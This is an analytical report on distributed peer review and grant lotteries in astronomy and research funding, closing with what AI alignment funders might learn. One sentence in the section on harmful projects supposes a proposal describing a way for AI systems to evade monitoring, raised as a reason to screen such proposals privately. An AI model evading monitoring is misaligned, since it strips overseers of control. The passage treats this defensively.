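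In an update covering six rounds, Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) found no significant bias linked to reviewers' career stage, although senior scientists graded slightly more harshly. Applicants often rated students' comments among the most useful. Ratings of the panels' comments also improved a little, possibly because panel members now had half as many proposals to read. Both operational reports cover reviewer matching, grades and satisfaction, but neither measures novelty or risk.

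In its current guidelines, from October 2025, ESO urges reviewers to take risky projects seriously if they are well designed and could have a large impact, even when success is uncertain. Merrifield and Saari hoped a similar instruction would prevent mediocrity, and it has a better chance of working at ESO, which doesn't reward reviewers for conformity. But ESO hasn't reported whether reviewers follow it. Another of ESO's criteria could count against unfamiliar ideas, which usually need more explaining. A proposal has to give enough background for a non-specialist, and reviewers may count a failure to do so as a weakness.

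In 2026 ESO created a separate proposal channel for distributed review. The main call had become annual, so people with a new idea could otherwise have waited up to a year to apply. ESO's *Fast Track Channel (FTC)* describes a shorter cycle for "new and timely scientific ideas" that need no more than 30 hours of telescope time. In the first call, applicants had 19 days to submit a proposal and three weeks to review ten others, and observations could begin on 1 September, 11 weeks after the submission deadline.

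The call attracted 244 valid proposals requesting about 1,970 hours, when 460 were available (ESO, 2026). ESO eventually allocated 505 hours, according to its *Fast Track Channel FTC 117A Time Allocation* (2026), and plans a second call.

The channel's rules don't select for novelty, although its stated purpose makes it sound like a programme for novel research. Any scientific topic qualifies. Applicants must explain why their observations can't wait, but reviewers never see the explanation. The main safeguard is that a team can't resubmit an idea that ESO rejected in the last annual round. The proposal is therefore new to ESO from that team, but it may be ordinary astronomy. The channel's speed could still help novel work, because a scientist can act on an unexpected result soon after finding it.

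### Finding reviewers for an unfamiliar idea

For its routine rounds, ESO replaced the experiment's text matching with keywords. Applicants choose a few keywords from a fixed list, in order of importance, to describe their proposal and their own expertise. A program then assigns reviewers whose keywords fit the proposal. In one of the first rounds, about 1% of ESO's pairings of reviewer and proposal had no keyword in common, compared with 49% in a random assignment.

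Keyword matching works well for established topics. But Jerabkova and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 update that a fixed list of keywords falls behind as a field changes and that some users don't keep their profiles current. A proposal on an emerging subject may have to use an old keyword, which would send it to experts in the old subject. Text matching adapts faster, but it depends on what people have already published, and a new combination of ideas may not resemble anyone's papers.

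It isn't clear whether poor matching hurts such proposals, and the Harvard experiment was too imprecise to tell. ESO says it deliberately includes some non-specialist reviewers to reduce systematic effects. Observatories are still working on better matching, and the most advanced method isn't necessarily the best, judging by the title of *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026).

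### AI-written reviews

Distributed review requires hundreds of busy people to review proposals, so some will be tempted to let a chatbot do the work. A new confidentiality agreement bars reviewers from using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to process or analyse proposals without ESO's written consent (Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat, 2025).

A survey of about 2,300 lead applicants received 827 replies. About 23% of respondents said they used AI to help draft proposals, mostly to make the text clearer, but only 3.4% said they used it for reviewing. If a proposal's ten reviewers were a random sample of the respondents, the chance that at least one had used AI for reviewing would be about 29%. People may have been reluctant to admit using AI, and its use has probably grown since the survey.

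Some respondents worried that AI would make proposals less creative and more alike. In an earlier ESO test, Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues (2024) found that proposals adjusted with ChatGPT tended to receive lower grades than the originals. This result concerns quality rather than novelty, and it may no longer hold because models have improved a lot since then. The ban on AI reviewing protects confidentiality. ESO hasn't published evidence on whether AI reviewers would treat unusual proposals better or worse than astronomers do.

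### A much larger switch at ALMA

ALMA, an international radio observatory in Chile in which ESO is a partner, has used distributed review more widely than ESO. It introduced the method for most proposals in 2021 and extended it to nearly all the next year. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) found that applicants rated 73% of the comments in the first round as helpful and thought students' comments were about as good as senior researchers'.

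In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) have since compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review. Their data include more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews, giving the study far more statistical power than ESO's experiment.

Their results on agreement are similar. They took pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had read and counted how often both reviewers preferred the same one. Chance alone would give 50%. Applicants agreed 56% to 57% of the time, and so did panel members before their meetings. After discussion, panel members agreed 63% to 71% of the time. Some of that rise reflects members adjusting their scores after hearing one another. Carpenter and Corvillón also cite studies in which separate panels reached quite different results on the same proposals.

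ALMA's reviewers each rank ten proposals instead of grading them. About 26% of proposals received both a first place and a last place from different reviewers, compared with about 41% expected if all ten reviewers ranked at random. Carpenter and Corvillón simulated the same procedure using scores that past panelists gave before their meetings, and found nearly the same spread of opinion, which applicants couldn't see under the panel system.

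The closest evidence on novelty is the range of topics among the top-ranked proposals, which didn't narrow when the panel discussion was removed. ALMA has 58 scientific keywords, and about 87% of those in use appeared among the top 15% of proposals under both panels and distributed review. When a computer analysis sorted the texts into 100 topics, the corresponding figures were 75% for panels and 79% for distributed review.

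However, ALMA could cover all 58 keywords with routine projects. Carpenter and Corvillón say that their measures don't capture conceptual novelty or support for high-risk subfields, and that panel discussions might affect these in ways they couldn't detect.

In one change that may be relevant, requests for 40 to 50 hours, the largest Carpenter and Corvillón examined, ranked higher under distributed review than under panels. They attribute this mainly to ALMA's advice, which had begun to encourage more ambitious projects at about the same time. If they are right, an observatory can influence which proposals rank well by saying what it wants, which is weak evidence that ESO's instruction about high-risk proposals could work. But the advice may have changed what people submitted rather than how reviewers judged it.

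The ALMA evidence, like most of the lottery evidence, is a before-and-after comparison. ALMA began fully hiding applicants' names when it introduced distributed review, and it later changed how it matched reviewers to proposals. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage. Anonymity is a more likely cause than distributed review, because the decline began when ALMA first obscured who was leading each team, one round before it switched most proposals to distributed review.

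### Why telescope time isn't like a grant

Astronomers were well placed to try distributed review because an award of telescope time is small. If a risky ten-hour observation finds nothing, the observatory has lost about a night, whereas a failed research grant can use up several years of salaries. ESO still gives its largest requests to panels, so its experience with distributed review comes mostly from smaller requests, where a mistake wastes little.

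For most of the period that ESO has studied, a rejected applicant could also try again in six months with ten sets of comments on the proposal. A rejected grant applicant may wait a year or more and run out of money in the meantime.

The applicants all work in astronomy and use the same few telescopes, so most of them can tell whether a proposed observation makes sense. They don't have to decide whether it is technically possible, because ESO's instrument specialists check the proposals that are likely to get telescope time. This could matter for unusual ideas, because Azoulay and Greenblatt's results at the US National Institutes of Health suggest that reviewers may object to risk more than to novelty, and ESO's reviewers largely don't have to judge technical risk. In a grant competition, the same reviewers usually have to judge the idea, the method and the team.

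Finally, an ESO applicant competes with hundreds of others for a few hours of telescope time each, so marking down one rival's proposal does little to improve the applicant's own chances. Reviewers would have a much stronger reason to be unfair in a grant call where 30 applicants compete for several years of funding.

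## Does distributed review work for grants, and does it help novel proposals?

Funders in Germany and Britain have used distributed review to award grants, and it works in practice. Applicants complete their reviews, decisions come weeks or months sooner, and there is little sign so far that rivals mark each other down. Nobody has yet shown that it helps novel proposals. It could even hurt them, because it collects more reviews of each proposal. If reviewers tend to dislike novelty, more reviews make it less likely that a novel proposal will succeed by being assigned the few who like it.

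### One call, two sets of judges

The best evidence comes from "Open Up", a Volkswagen Foundation programme for new lines of research in the humanities and cultural studies. In 2024 the foundation put all 140 proposals through both distributed review and its usual panel review, and funded the winners from each. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as Reviewers*. Some of them work for the foundation and others for the Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders make decisions.

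Hanna Denecke, who leads the foundation team involved, gives three reasons for the trial in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (2025). The jury had too many applications to read, its members couldn't cover every subject, and the foundation worried that juries produce "consensus instead of risk".

The 140 proposals were short and anonymous, and had 323 applicants between them. Each applicant reviewed four or five proposals, so nearly every proposal received ten reviews. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. On the other route, staff cut the 140 proposals to 70, and eight panellists assessed those and met to discuss 42.

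The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose 11, but only three were on both lists. Two random lists of those sizes would share fewer than one proposal on average, and would share three or more about 3% of the time. So the applicants and the panel probably agreed a little more than they would have by chance.

Nine of the applicants' ten choices survived the staff's cut and eight reached the panel discussion (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025, *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*). The Volkswagen Foundation calls this a high level of agreement. But a chart by Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators, shows the panel's winners spread across the full range of the applicants' scores, so the applicants must have thought some of them quite poor.

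### Would the applicants agree with themselves?

Scores vary so much that even two groups of applicants would choose different winners, so a small overlap between applicants' and panels' choices doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Stafford and colleagues tested this variation by drawing 500 new samples from the scores. On average, 5.49 of the original ten winners won again. No proposal won in every sample, and about three quarters of the 140 proposals won in at least one.

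Stafford attributes 19% of the variation in scores to differences between proposals and 9% to some reviewers being stricter than others. The abstract of *Applicants as Reviewers* roughly reverses these figures, with 9% for proposals and 20% for reviewers. Stafford's figures are probably right, because they match the more detailed results published with them. In both versions, about 70% of the variation comes from particular reviewers' reactions to particular proposals, or from inconsistency.

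By Stafford's figures, if scores follow a bell curve, two separate groups of applicants, each supplying ten reviews per proposal, would agree on only about four of their ten winners. The applicants and the panel agreed on three, which is compatible with their having similar preferences. Panels also disagree with each other. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* cites Dutch research in which two panels that judged the same proposals agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

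### Faster, but more work

The applicants finished their reviews in six weeks, while the panel route took 13 to 14 weeks. But according to Denecke, the applicants spent 1,763 hours in total, more than six times the 279 hours that the staff and panel spent, including the panel meeting. The foundation's headline claim that review time fell by about 60% refers to the average time per person.

Some of that time went into closer reading. The typical proposal received about 12 hours of reading under distributed review, compared with between 45 minutes and four hours under panel review. Stafford estimates that giving each applicant one fewer proposal to review would cut the workload by 20% to 25% and still provide more than seven reviews per proposal.

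In a survey after the results, 83% of funded respondents and 60% of unfunded ones felt positive about entering another call of this kind. Only 127 of the 323 applicants replied, and 30 of those had been funded. The Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver* also takes an 18% rise in submissions at the second round as a sign that applicants accept the method. But first-round proposals had two chances of winning, and hearing about that might have attracted people who don't much like reviewing.

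### The British trials

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) first tried distributed review on fellowships for early-career researchers who study how AI is changing science. Under the scheme's rules (UKRI, 2025), applicants reviewed an average of eight applications each. Their scores determined the ranking, and any exact ties would be settled by lottery.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that this saved about three months and was 53% to 65% faster than a typical UKRI call. The unit is a government team that runs experiments on research funding. In its survey, 84% of applicants said the process expanded their knowledge of the field, and 88% said it improved their grant writing. No panel judged the same applications, so we cannot know which projects a panel would have preferred. Some of the time saved may also be due to differences between this call and UKRI's others.

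UKRI said it would use the method for more of its high-volume calls from October 2026. It is also working on the method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada. The expansion is part of a plan to cut the median decision time for applicant-led proposals from 195 days to 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

One of the newer trials, the Pioneer Awards from UKRI's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), is more relevant to novelty because it funds adventurous ideas that lack preliminary data. BBSRC (2025) planned about 18 grants of up to roughly £350,000 each, and thought applicants could help identify the most promising ideas because the scheme accepts so much risk.

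The awards combine distributed review with a lottery. Applicants first score one another's proposals after reading only the summary and the "vision" section. The 90 to 120 highest-scoring proposals go to an expert panel, which reads them in full. BBSRC intends to fund the exceptional proposals outright and draw lots among the strong ones. If applicants penalise novelty at the first stage, the lottery can't help the proposals they reject.

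UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2026), a survey of the scheme's applicants, closed in August 2026, and the evaluation results are not yet available. The evaluation could be unusually informative because BBSRC also assigned at least one panel member to each application at the first stage. Researchers could compare how applicants and experts scored the same novel ideas, including those that did not advance past that stage.

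### An American reward for predicting the consensus

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned a pilot for its sensors programme in 2013. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* describes groups of 25 to 40 proposals, in which each lead applicant would review seven. Applicants had to rank these in the order they expected the whole group to choose, whatever their own preferences. NSF adopted Merrifield and Saari's reward for matching the consensus, which the European Southern Observatory later left out:

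bonus = 2 places × (1 − total number of places by which the two rankings differ ÷ 24)

NSF said it didn't want to discourage highly innovative proposals, but its rule has the same drawback as Merrifield and Saari's original. If a reviewer ranked a speculative proposal first when the group put it sixth, and otherwise predicted the group's ranking perfectly, her own proposal would move up about 1.2 places instead of two. The difference is small, but it could decide whether she gets a grant if her proposal is close to the funding line.

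UKRI's rules have no such reward, so its reviewers lose nothing by supporting an unpopular idea, provided they justify their scores.

### Can rivals be trusted?

As with telescope time, applicants gain little by marking down rivals in a large call. In "Open Up", each applicant scored only about 3% of competing proposals. Cutting a rival's score from 7 to 1 would lower that proposal's average by 0.6 points, or by less if the trimming removed the 1. But in a smaller call, with 30 applicants who each review eight proposals, one dishonest reviewer could affect more than a quarter of competing proposals.

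UKRI's two separate pools remove this incentive, and UKRI also doesn't let applicants from the same institution review each other. Splitting the applications has a drawback in a small call, because one pool may contain more of the good ones. Benson Marshall and colleagues say it seems to work best when the proposals are similar.

Stafford found no evidence of strategic scoring in the German trial, even though applicants could in theory have gained from it. Many gave rivals top scores. However, Stafford's summary of the trial's interviews lists "some evidence of gaming", though this may reflect suspicion more than anything people saw. Stafford thinks most applicants acted in good faith and none knew how to score to their own advantage. Both could change after several rounds, once applicants have learned how the ranking works.

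Safeguards against cheating can also affect honest disagreement. When an application to the Pioneer Awards gets very different scores, moderators advise on which reviews to exclude. This could lead to excluding an unfair attack on an unusual idea, or a review from the only person who saw the idea's value.

### Showing an idea to the competition

Applicants also worry that reviewers will steal their ideas. UKRI's reviewers must keep proposals confidential, delete any copies afterwards and not enter them into AI tools. These rules are hard to enforce because reviewers can still remember the ideas after deleting their copies.

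People interviewed about the German trial weren't very worried about reviewers stealing ideas, because the projects were often so unusual. This is plausible in the humanities, where a rival would need the same sources and interests to carry out the project. In a fast-moving laboratory field, a rival with the right equipment might need only the idea. Nobody has checked whether reviewers later used the proposals, and theft might take years to discover.

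Fear that reviewers will steal ideas could reduce novelty even if it is unfounded. Scientists with the most original ideas have more worth stealing than those with routine proposals, so they may not want ten competitors to read their applications. They might apply elsewhere or leave out the crucial detail, and a comparison of the submitted proposals would not show this.

### Do applicants know enough?

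In "Open Up", about seven of the ten reviewers on an average proposal came from a matching discipline. Applicants and panellists were equally confident in their own expertise, though confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. UKRI did not try to match reviewers by expertise in its fellowship trial, but the Pioneer Awards match them using up to five keywords from each applicant.

Applicants' opinions differ widely. Before the German trial, 77% expected the process to find appropriate reviewers (Research on Research Institute, *Researchers optimistic about Distributed Peer Review*, 2024). In the British fellowship trial, 66% of those surveyed disagreed that it would find appropriate reviewers for their application (Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*). The lack of matching may explain some of the difference.

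Stafford thinks distributed review suits calls whose applicants all work in similar areas, and interdisciplinary calls, where applicants have to write for outsiders anyway. It is harder to use in a broad call, where, for example, a lone applicant who studies Egyptian hieroglyphics would have no specialist reviewer. A proposal in a new field could have the same problem even in a narrow call. In traditional review, the funder can look for an expert outside the applicant pool, but in a tiny field that expert may well be a friend or rival of the applicant.

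### Were the applicants' choices more novel?

Before the "Open Up" trial, 70% of surveyed applicants expected distributed review to choose more adventurous proposals than the panel would. The published results don't show whether they were right, because they include no independent measure of novelty for the seven proposals that only the applicants chose or the eight that only the panel chose.

The closest evidence on novelty comes from scores for originality, one of the review criteria. These scores were the strongest predictor of the overall score among both applicants and panellists. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a halo effect, in which reviewers who like a proposal give it high marks for everything. A reviewer who doesn't understand a novel idea could also give it a low mark for originality. The result also gives no reason to think that applicants value originality more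 than panellists do.

Some interviewees thought distributed review favoured innovative work, and that applicants had judged the ideas while the panel judged the quality of the proposals. But one member of the foundation's staff said that to fund risky projects, "I would maybe advocate and go for the panel meeting", even though the foundation had started the trial partly out of concern that its juries avoided risk. These are impressions from about 20 interviews, in which successful applicants outnumbered unsuccessful ones.

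The foundation could answer the question by having independent experts score all 140 anonymous proposals for novelty, then testing whether the more novel ones fared better or worse in the applicants' scores than in the panel's decisions. Comparing only the winners wouldn't be enough, because with seven proposals in one group and eight in the other, their average novelty would have to differ by more than a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Stafford and Butters say in *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction* that the foundation is evaluating a second round, which would provide more data.

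### More reviewers can make a bias more decisive

A common argument for distributed review is that extra reviewers make scores more reliable. The UK Metascience Unit found that agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Stafford's figures for the German process, ten reviews would give a reliability of about 0.7, and about 38 would give 0.9. Stafford and Butters say no number of reviews would make that process completely consistent, which is true of any number a funder could realistically get.

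A high figure on this scale doesn't show that reviewers are right. If they all dislike novel proposals, their shared dislike counts as agreement.

Suppose every reviewer takes one point off novel proposals, and individual scores otherwise vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. With *n* reviewers per proposal, the gap between two proposals' average scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/*n*), which is 1.63 for three reviewers and 1 for eight. If scores follow a bell curve, a novel proposal's chance of beating a conventional one is:

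| Reviewers per proposal | If the two are equally good | If the novel one is two points better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 8 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% |

Without the penalty, two equally good proposals would each win half the time. With the penalty and three reviewers, the novel proposal wins about a quarter of the time, because random errors in the scores sometimes outweigh the penalty. Extra reviewers average out those errors but not the penalty, so the novel proposal loses more often.

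More reviewers help a novel proposal that is good enough to overcome the penalty, as the last column shows, but hurt one that is only as good as its rivals or slightly better. A novel proposal that is exactly one point better has an even chance with any number of reviewers.

The same problem can arise when most reviewers are fair. Suppose one reviewer in three takes three points off novel proposals and the others take off nothing. The average loss is still one point. A novel proposal with three reviewers has a 30% chance of avoiding all the hostile ones, while one with eight has a 4% chance.

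A trimmed mean would help in this second case by removing some of the hostile scores. But it would hurt a novel proposal that depends on one or two enthusiasts, because it also removes unusually high scores. A golden ticket, by contrast, lets one enthusiastic reviewer decide that a proposal should be funded.

### Would applicants treat novelty differently?

Distributed review can therefore help novel proposals only if applicants penalise novelty less than panel members do, and a slightly smaller penalty isn't enough. In the example above, eight applicants would have to reduce the penalty from 1 point to about 0.6 just to give an equally good novel proposal the same 27% chance it has with three panel members.

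Distributed review might help novel proposals. The applicants who act as reviewers include junior researchers, who have spent less time working within their field's conventions and may have less interest in defending them. Applicants also come from a wider range of backgrounds than the members of a small panel. And because they never meet, distributed review would avoid any penalty for novelty that arises in panel discussions, such as the small penalty at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

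Nobody has shown, though, that junior reviewers are especially generous to novel proposals. At the European Southern Observatory, senior astronomers graded slightly more harshly than junior ones, but grading every proposal more generously doesn't improve a novel one's ranking.

Distributed review may also send proposals to people who work on closely related topics, and in the Harvard experiment, experts closer to a proposal's topic gave lower scores. Stafford found in "Open Up" that reviewers from nearby and distant disciplines gave about the same scores. But discipline is a crude measure of distance, since two historians may work on very different topics.

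More worryingly, the "Open Up" reviewers gave lower scores to proposals they were less certain about, as measured by the gap between the lowest and highest scores they recorded having considered. If unfamiliar ideas make reviewers less certain, proposals containing them will tend to lose points. Proposals with more uncertain reviewers didn't finish significantly lower in the final ranking, but the result was close enough to the usual threshold (*p* = 0.083) that an effect remains quite possible.

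Perhaps the best argument for using applicants as reviewers is that a call for unusual ideas attracts people who do unusual work. If the Swiss Sinergia programme had used distributed review, for example, scientists with a record of novel work would have made up a larger share of the reviewers than of a panel chosen at random from Swiss universities. But they would still have been heavily outnumbered, and people who do novel work don't necessarily like other people's novel ideas.

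This argument is much weaker for an ordinary call, where most applicants propose fairly conventional work. UKRI chooses which calls to review this way largely because they attract many applications, so most of its expansion of distributed review may involve reviewers with no particular preference for novelty.

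## What can funders of AI alignment research take from this evidence?

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. They draw on fields such as computer science, mathematics and economics, and much of their work concerns systems more capable than any they can test today.

Several funders of AI alignment research want exploratory portfolios, meaning sets of grants spread over varied, unproven ideas, many of which will probably fail. None of the trials described so far involved alignment proposals, so these funders have to work out which findings would apply to their field. A lottery alone probably won't make their grants much more novel. It could still suit small seed grants, where good proposals outnumber the grants available and the funder wants to know whether its money makes a difference.

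### How alignment funders choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of who gives what, records 226 grants from it in 2025 and projects about $1 billion in 2026. Individual grantmakers have a lot of power there. According to the organisation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

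Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it wants ambitious projects, which may or may not be unproven. Its 2025 technical call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, asked for only a 300-word expression of interest and welcomed people who had barely thought about the topics. Its AI teams have since put more effort into deciding which organisations are missing and recruiting founders for them, as a staff member explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

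The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and uses temporary evaluators called recommenders. For each application, a recommender enters how valuable the first dollars would be and how that value changes as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these into suggested amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round that had twelve recommenders and recommended $34.3 million.

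The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says this system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". It works somewhat like a golden ticket, except that money a recommender directs to one project isn't available for another. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who have first won a "Speculation Grant" from one of its trusted individuals, and over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one.

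In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's software, opened a similar platform, *Lightcone Commons*, to other donors. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors rank evaluators by how much they trust them. Two donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months.

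Small, speculative projects used to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total from 2017. In 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it, and some planned to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. There, one investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other managers read that assessment before adding their own scores. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a funding threshold of about 2.5 to 3 for the average score. The fund also says it will back work with a high risk of failure if success could be very valuable.

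The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, makes the most explicit case for exploratory work. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund will tolerate failure in its exploratory grants, which are typically below $150,000, and expects most of them to achieve little or nothing. It also favours open applications, arguing that they turn up projects nobody thought to ask for.

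The Alignment Project comes closest to an ordinary research council. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs it for a coalition of public, corporate and charitable funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Innovation means going "beyond incremental improvements to existing work". Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an adviser, and then a panel that excludes those advisers assesses the proposals. Each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria.

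UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It rejected about 700 before the shortlist and 41 after it, so a lottery among the shortlisted proposals would have come too late for most of the rejected applicants.

None of these funders describes choosing grants by lottery or having applicants score one another, and no alignment funder appears to have proposed either. The closest example is a $1 million round in July 2026. Its announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, invites people to "review applicants", but this may not mean that applicants review one another. UK Research and Innovation, a member of the Alignment Project's coalition, has used distributed peer review elsewhere.

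### Is there a penalty to correct?

Nobody has shown that alignment funders mark down novel proposals. Most of the evidence for a novelty penalty comes from panels of established academics in older fields, and alignment funders have partly avoided using such panels. If a penalty arises when a committee meets, as it seems to at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a funder that needs only two people to approve a grant may not have one.

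Their enthusiasm for bold ideas doesn't rule out a bias against novel research, because the European Research Council also told its panels not to avoid risk. One departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund describes a different pressure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Grants to individuals or companies, or for work close to policy, created legal and reputational risks for the fund's host organisation, and the manager gradually became less willing to consider them. This pressure penalises unusual kinds of grant rather than unusual ideas. A lottery wouldn't remove it, since the host would still have to approve the winners.

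The same manager says that full-time grantmakers rarely know an area deeply enough to back promising ideas that others overlook or consider low-status. If so, some novel ideas go unfunded because no grantmaker is confident enough to back them. A funder that decides in advance which projects should exist could miss other novel ideas.

AISI could use its existing applications to check whether its selection process penalises novelty. Applicants explain on the form how their work would be novel, so AISI holds more than 800 short answers, along with its decisions. Independent researchers could score the proposals for novelty without knowing those decisions, then test whether the more novel ones were less likely to reach the shortlist when feasibility and team strength were similar. They would need confidential access to the applications but no new grant round. It would make sense to do this before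 designing a remedy.

The ARM Fund's managers could immediately start writing down a first score before they read the investigator's assessment, because reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments moved their own scores towards the scores they saw.

### Small pools and familiar faces

Luck plays a larger part when a funder makes only a few grants. If five of 20 proposals are novel and a fund draws five winners at random, there is a 19% chance that it funds none of the novel ones. A fund that wants a varied portfolio could group the proposals by research approach and draw from each group, though somebody would have to choose the groups.

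Small pools are a bigger problem for distributed review, because each applicant judges a large share of the competition. An applicant in a narrow subfield might also recognise most of the proposals even with names removed. UKRI splits applicants into two pools so that reviewers can't improve their own chances, but they can still favour friends. The Alignment Project is better placed than most funders because its applicants come from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

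Grantmakers also know the applicants. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. In an older discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager described noting possible conflicts in a spreadsheet so that colleagues could decide whether the person with the conflict should withdraw from voting. This procedure addresses declared conflicts, but not the general advantage of being well known.

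A lottery prevents anyone from favouring a friend once applicants are in the pool. The funder would still need to prevent favouritism when deciding who enters it. Outside reviewers from neighbouring fields could help, as could anonymous first-stage applications. Anonymity is harder to justify for a project that could be dangerous if misused, so staff would have to check applicants' identities separately.

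### What counts as progress?

Alignment researchers disagree about which risks matter and which approaches could reduce them. SFF's 2025 results suggest how far evaluators' priorities can differ. The six recommenders in its main group recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the three in a group focused on freedom recommended about $1.56 million. For Lightcone Infrastructure, the main group recommended about $1.25 million and the freedom group $26,000. These gaps may exaggerate the disagreement, since evaluators may recommend little for a project when others are already covering its needs.

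Wide disagreement among reviewers strengthens the case for a lottery, because a draw discards less information when competent reviewers would rank the same fundable proposals in quite different orders. But disagreement also makes it harder to decide which proposals should enter the draw. A reviewer who thinks a whole line of research is useless may reject everything in it as low quality, and the draw will then choose only from approaches the reviewers already accept.

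Funders could reduce this problem by admitting any proposal that at least one reviewer approves, instead of requiring a majority. In the made-up example about New Zealand's three-member panels, 35% of conventional proposals and 22% of novel ones won a majority, while 78% and 66% won at least one approval. Novel proposals would therefore be about five sixths as likely to pass as conventional ones, up from about three fifths under majority voting. However, the pool would be much larger and contain more weak proposals.

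Disagreement also makes it harder to judge the results. Citations are a poor measure in a field where useful work can take forms other than academic papers. The ARM Fund counts a grant for Robert Miles's explanatory videos among its team's better ones, but those videos would score badly on any measure based on papers. Grantmakers also seldom put numbers on the results they expect. In comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager guessed that the fund made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants.

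### Projects that could do harm

Most science funders treat a failed project as money lost, but alignment funders also worry about projects that do harm. The ARM Fund tries to screen out work that could make dangerous AI look safe, or that could speed up AI progress significantly and leave less time to prepare. Such a project might look like good research and pass an ordinary quality threshold.

A few very harmful projects could outweigh a great many harmless failures, which matters when funders choose proposals by lottery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of 100 proposals would each do one unit of good and the other five would each do 20 units of harm. A draw without screening would do slightly more harm than good on average (95 − 100 = −5, or −0.05 per proposal). Screening out nine in ten of the harmful projects before the draw would raise the average to about 0.9 units of good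 per remaining proposal.

The screen should therefore come before the draw and, unlike the quality check, allow vetoes. A veto is a reasonable way to deal with serious harm, though a bad way to judge quality. To keep reviewers from rejecting proposals as too risky when they merely find them strange, the funder could require a written account of how the harm would happen and ask a second expert to review it.

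Distributed review could also do harm by circulating sensitive proposals. A proposal might describe a new way for AI systems to evade monitoring or an insight that would make them more capable, and eight or ten competing applicants would read it before anyone funded it. Staff would have to screen out such proposals before distributing the rest, and assess them privately.

One funder's screening also can't protect the whole field. In Lightcone Commons, donors can't block one another's grants. This helps unpopular ideas survive, but it also lets the least cautious donor decide whether a risky project goes ahead.

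### Short of time, but not always of money

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. A lottery draw takes minutes, but it needs a batch of applications, so early applicants have to wait for the deadline. SFF's rounds already take six to eight months. Distributed review took six weeks in the German trial, much longer than the 12 days in which a grantmaker can approve an application.

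Urgency also limits what funders can learn. The studies of novelty and citations followed researchers for three years or more. A funder that expects the world to change within that time needs outcomes it can observe after about a year, and judging by those outcomes will favour projects with quick, visible results over long theoretical ones.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says staff time limits it more than money does. One of its staff warned in a post that failing to hire one grantmaker can leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A draw among approved proposals is pointless if the funder can afford them all, as happened twice in New Zealand. A funder short of staff time could instead draw lots to decide which neglected applications its staff investigate next. This would give unknown applicants a chance, but staff would also spend time on some proposals that a quick look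 would have ruled out.

Small funds, by contrast, may well have to reject proposals they consider good. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, started with about $1 million, enough for ten grants of $100,000.

### The case for expert judgement

Grantmakers know things that an application doesn't contain. Coefficient Giving's staff have private information about grantees and have seen the results of hundreds of grants since 2015. They may know that a promising team is falling apart, or that an obscure researcher solved a problem another group had given up on. A lottery doesn't use this information once a proposal is in the pool.

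Funders can also improve a project instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The Alignment Project gives shortlisted applicants an adviser, and Coefficient Giving told some applicants to its 2025 call to revise and resubmit. A lottery can only choose among submitted applications, so if the most useful project is an organisation nobody has proposed, someone has to think of it and persuade a founder to leave another job.

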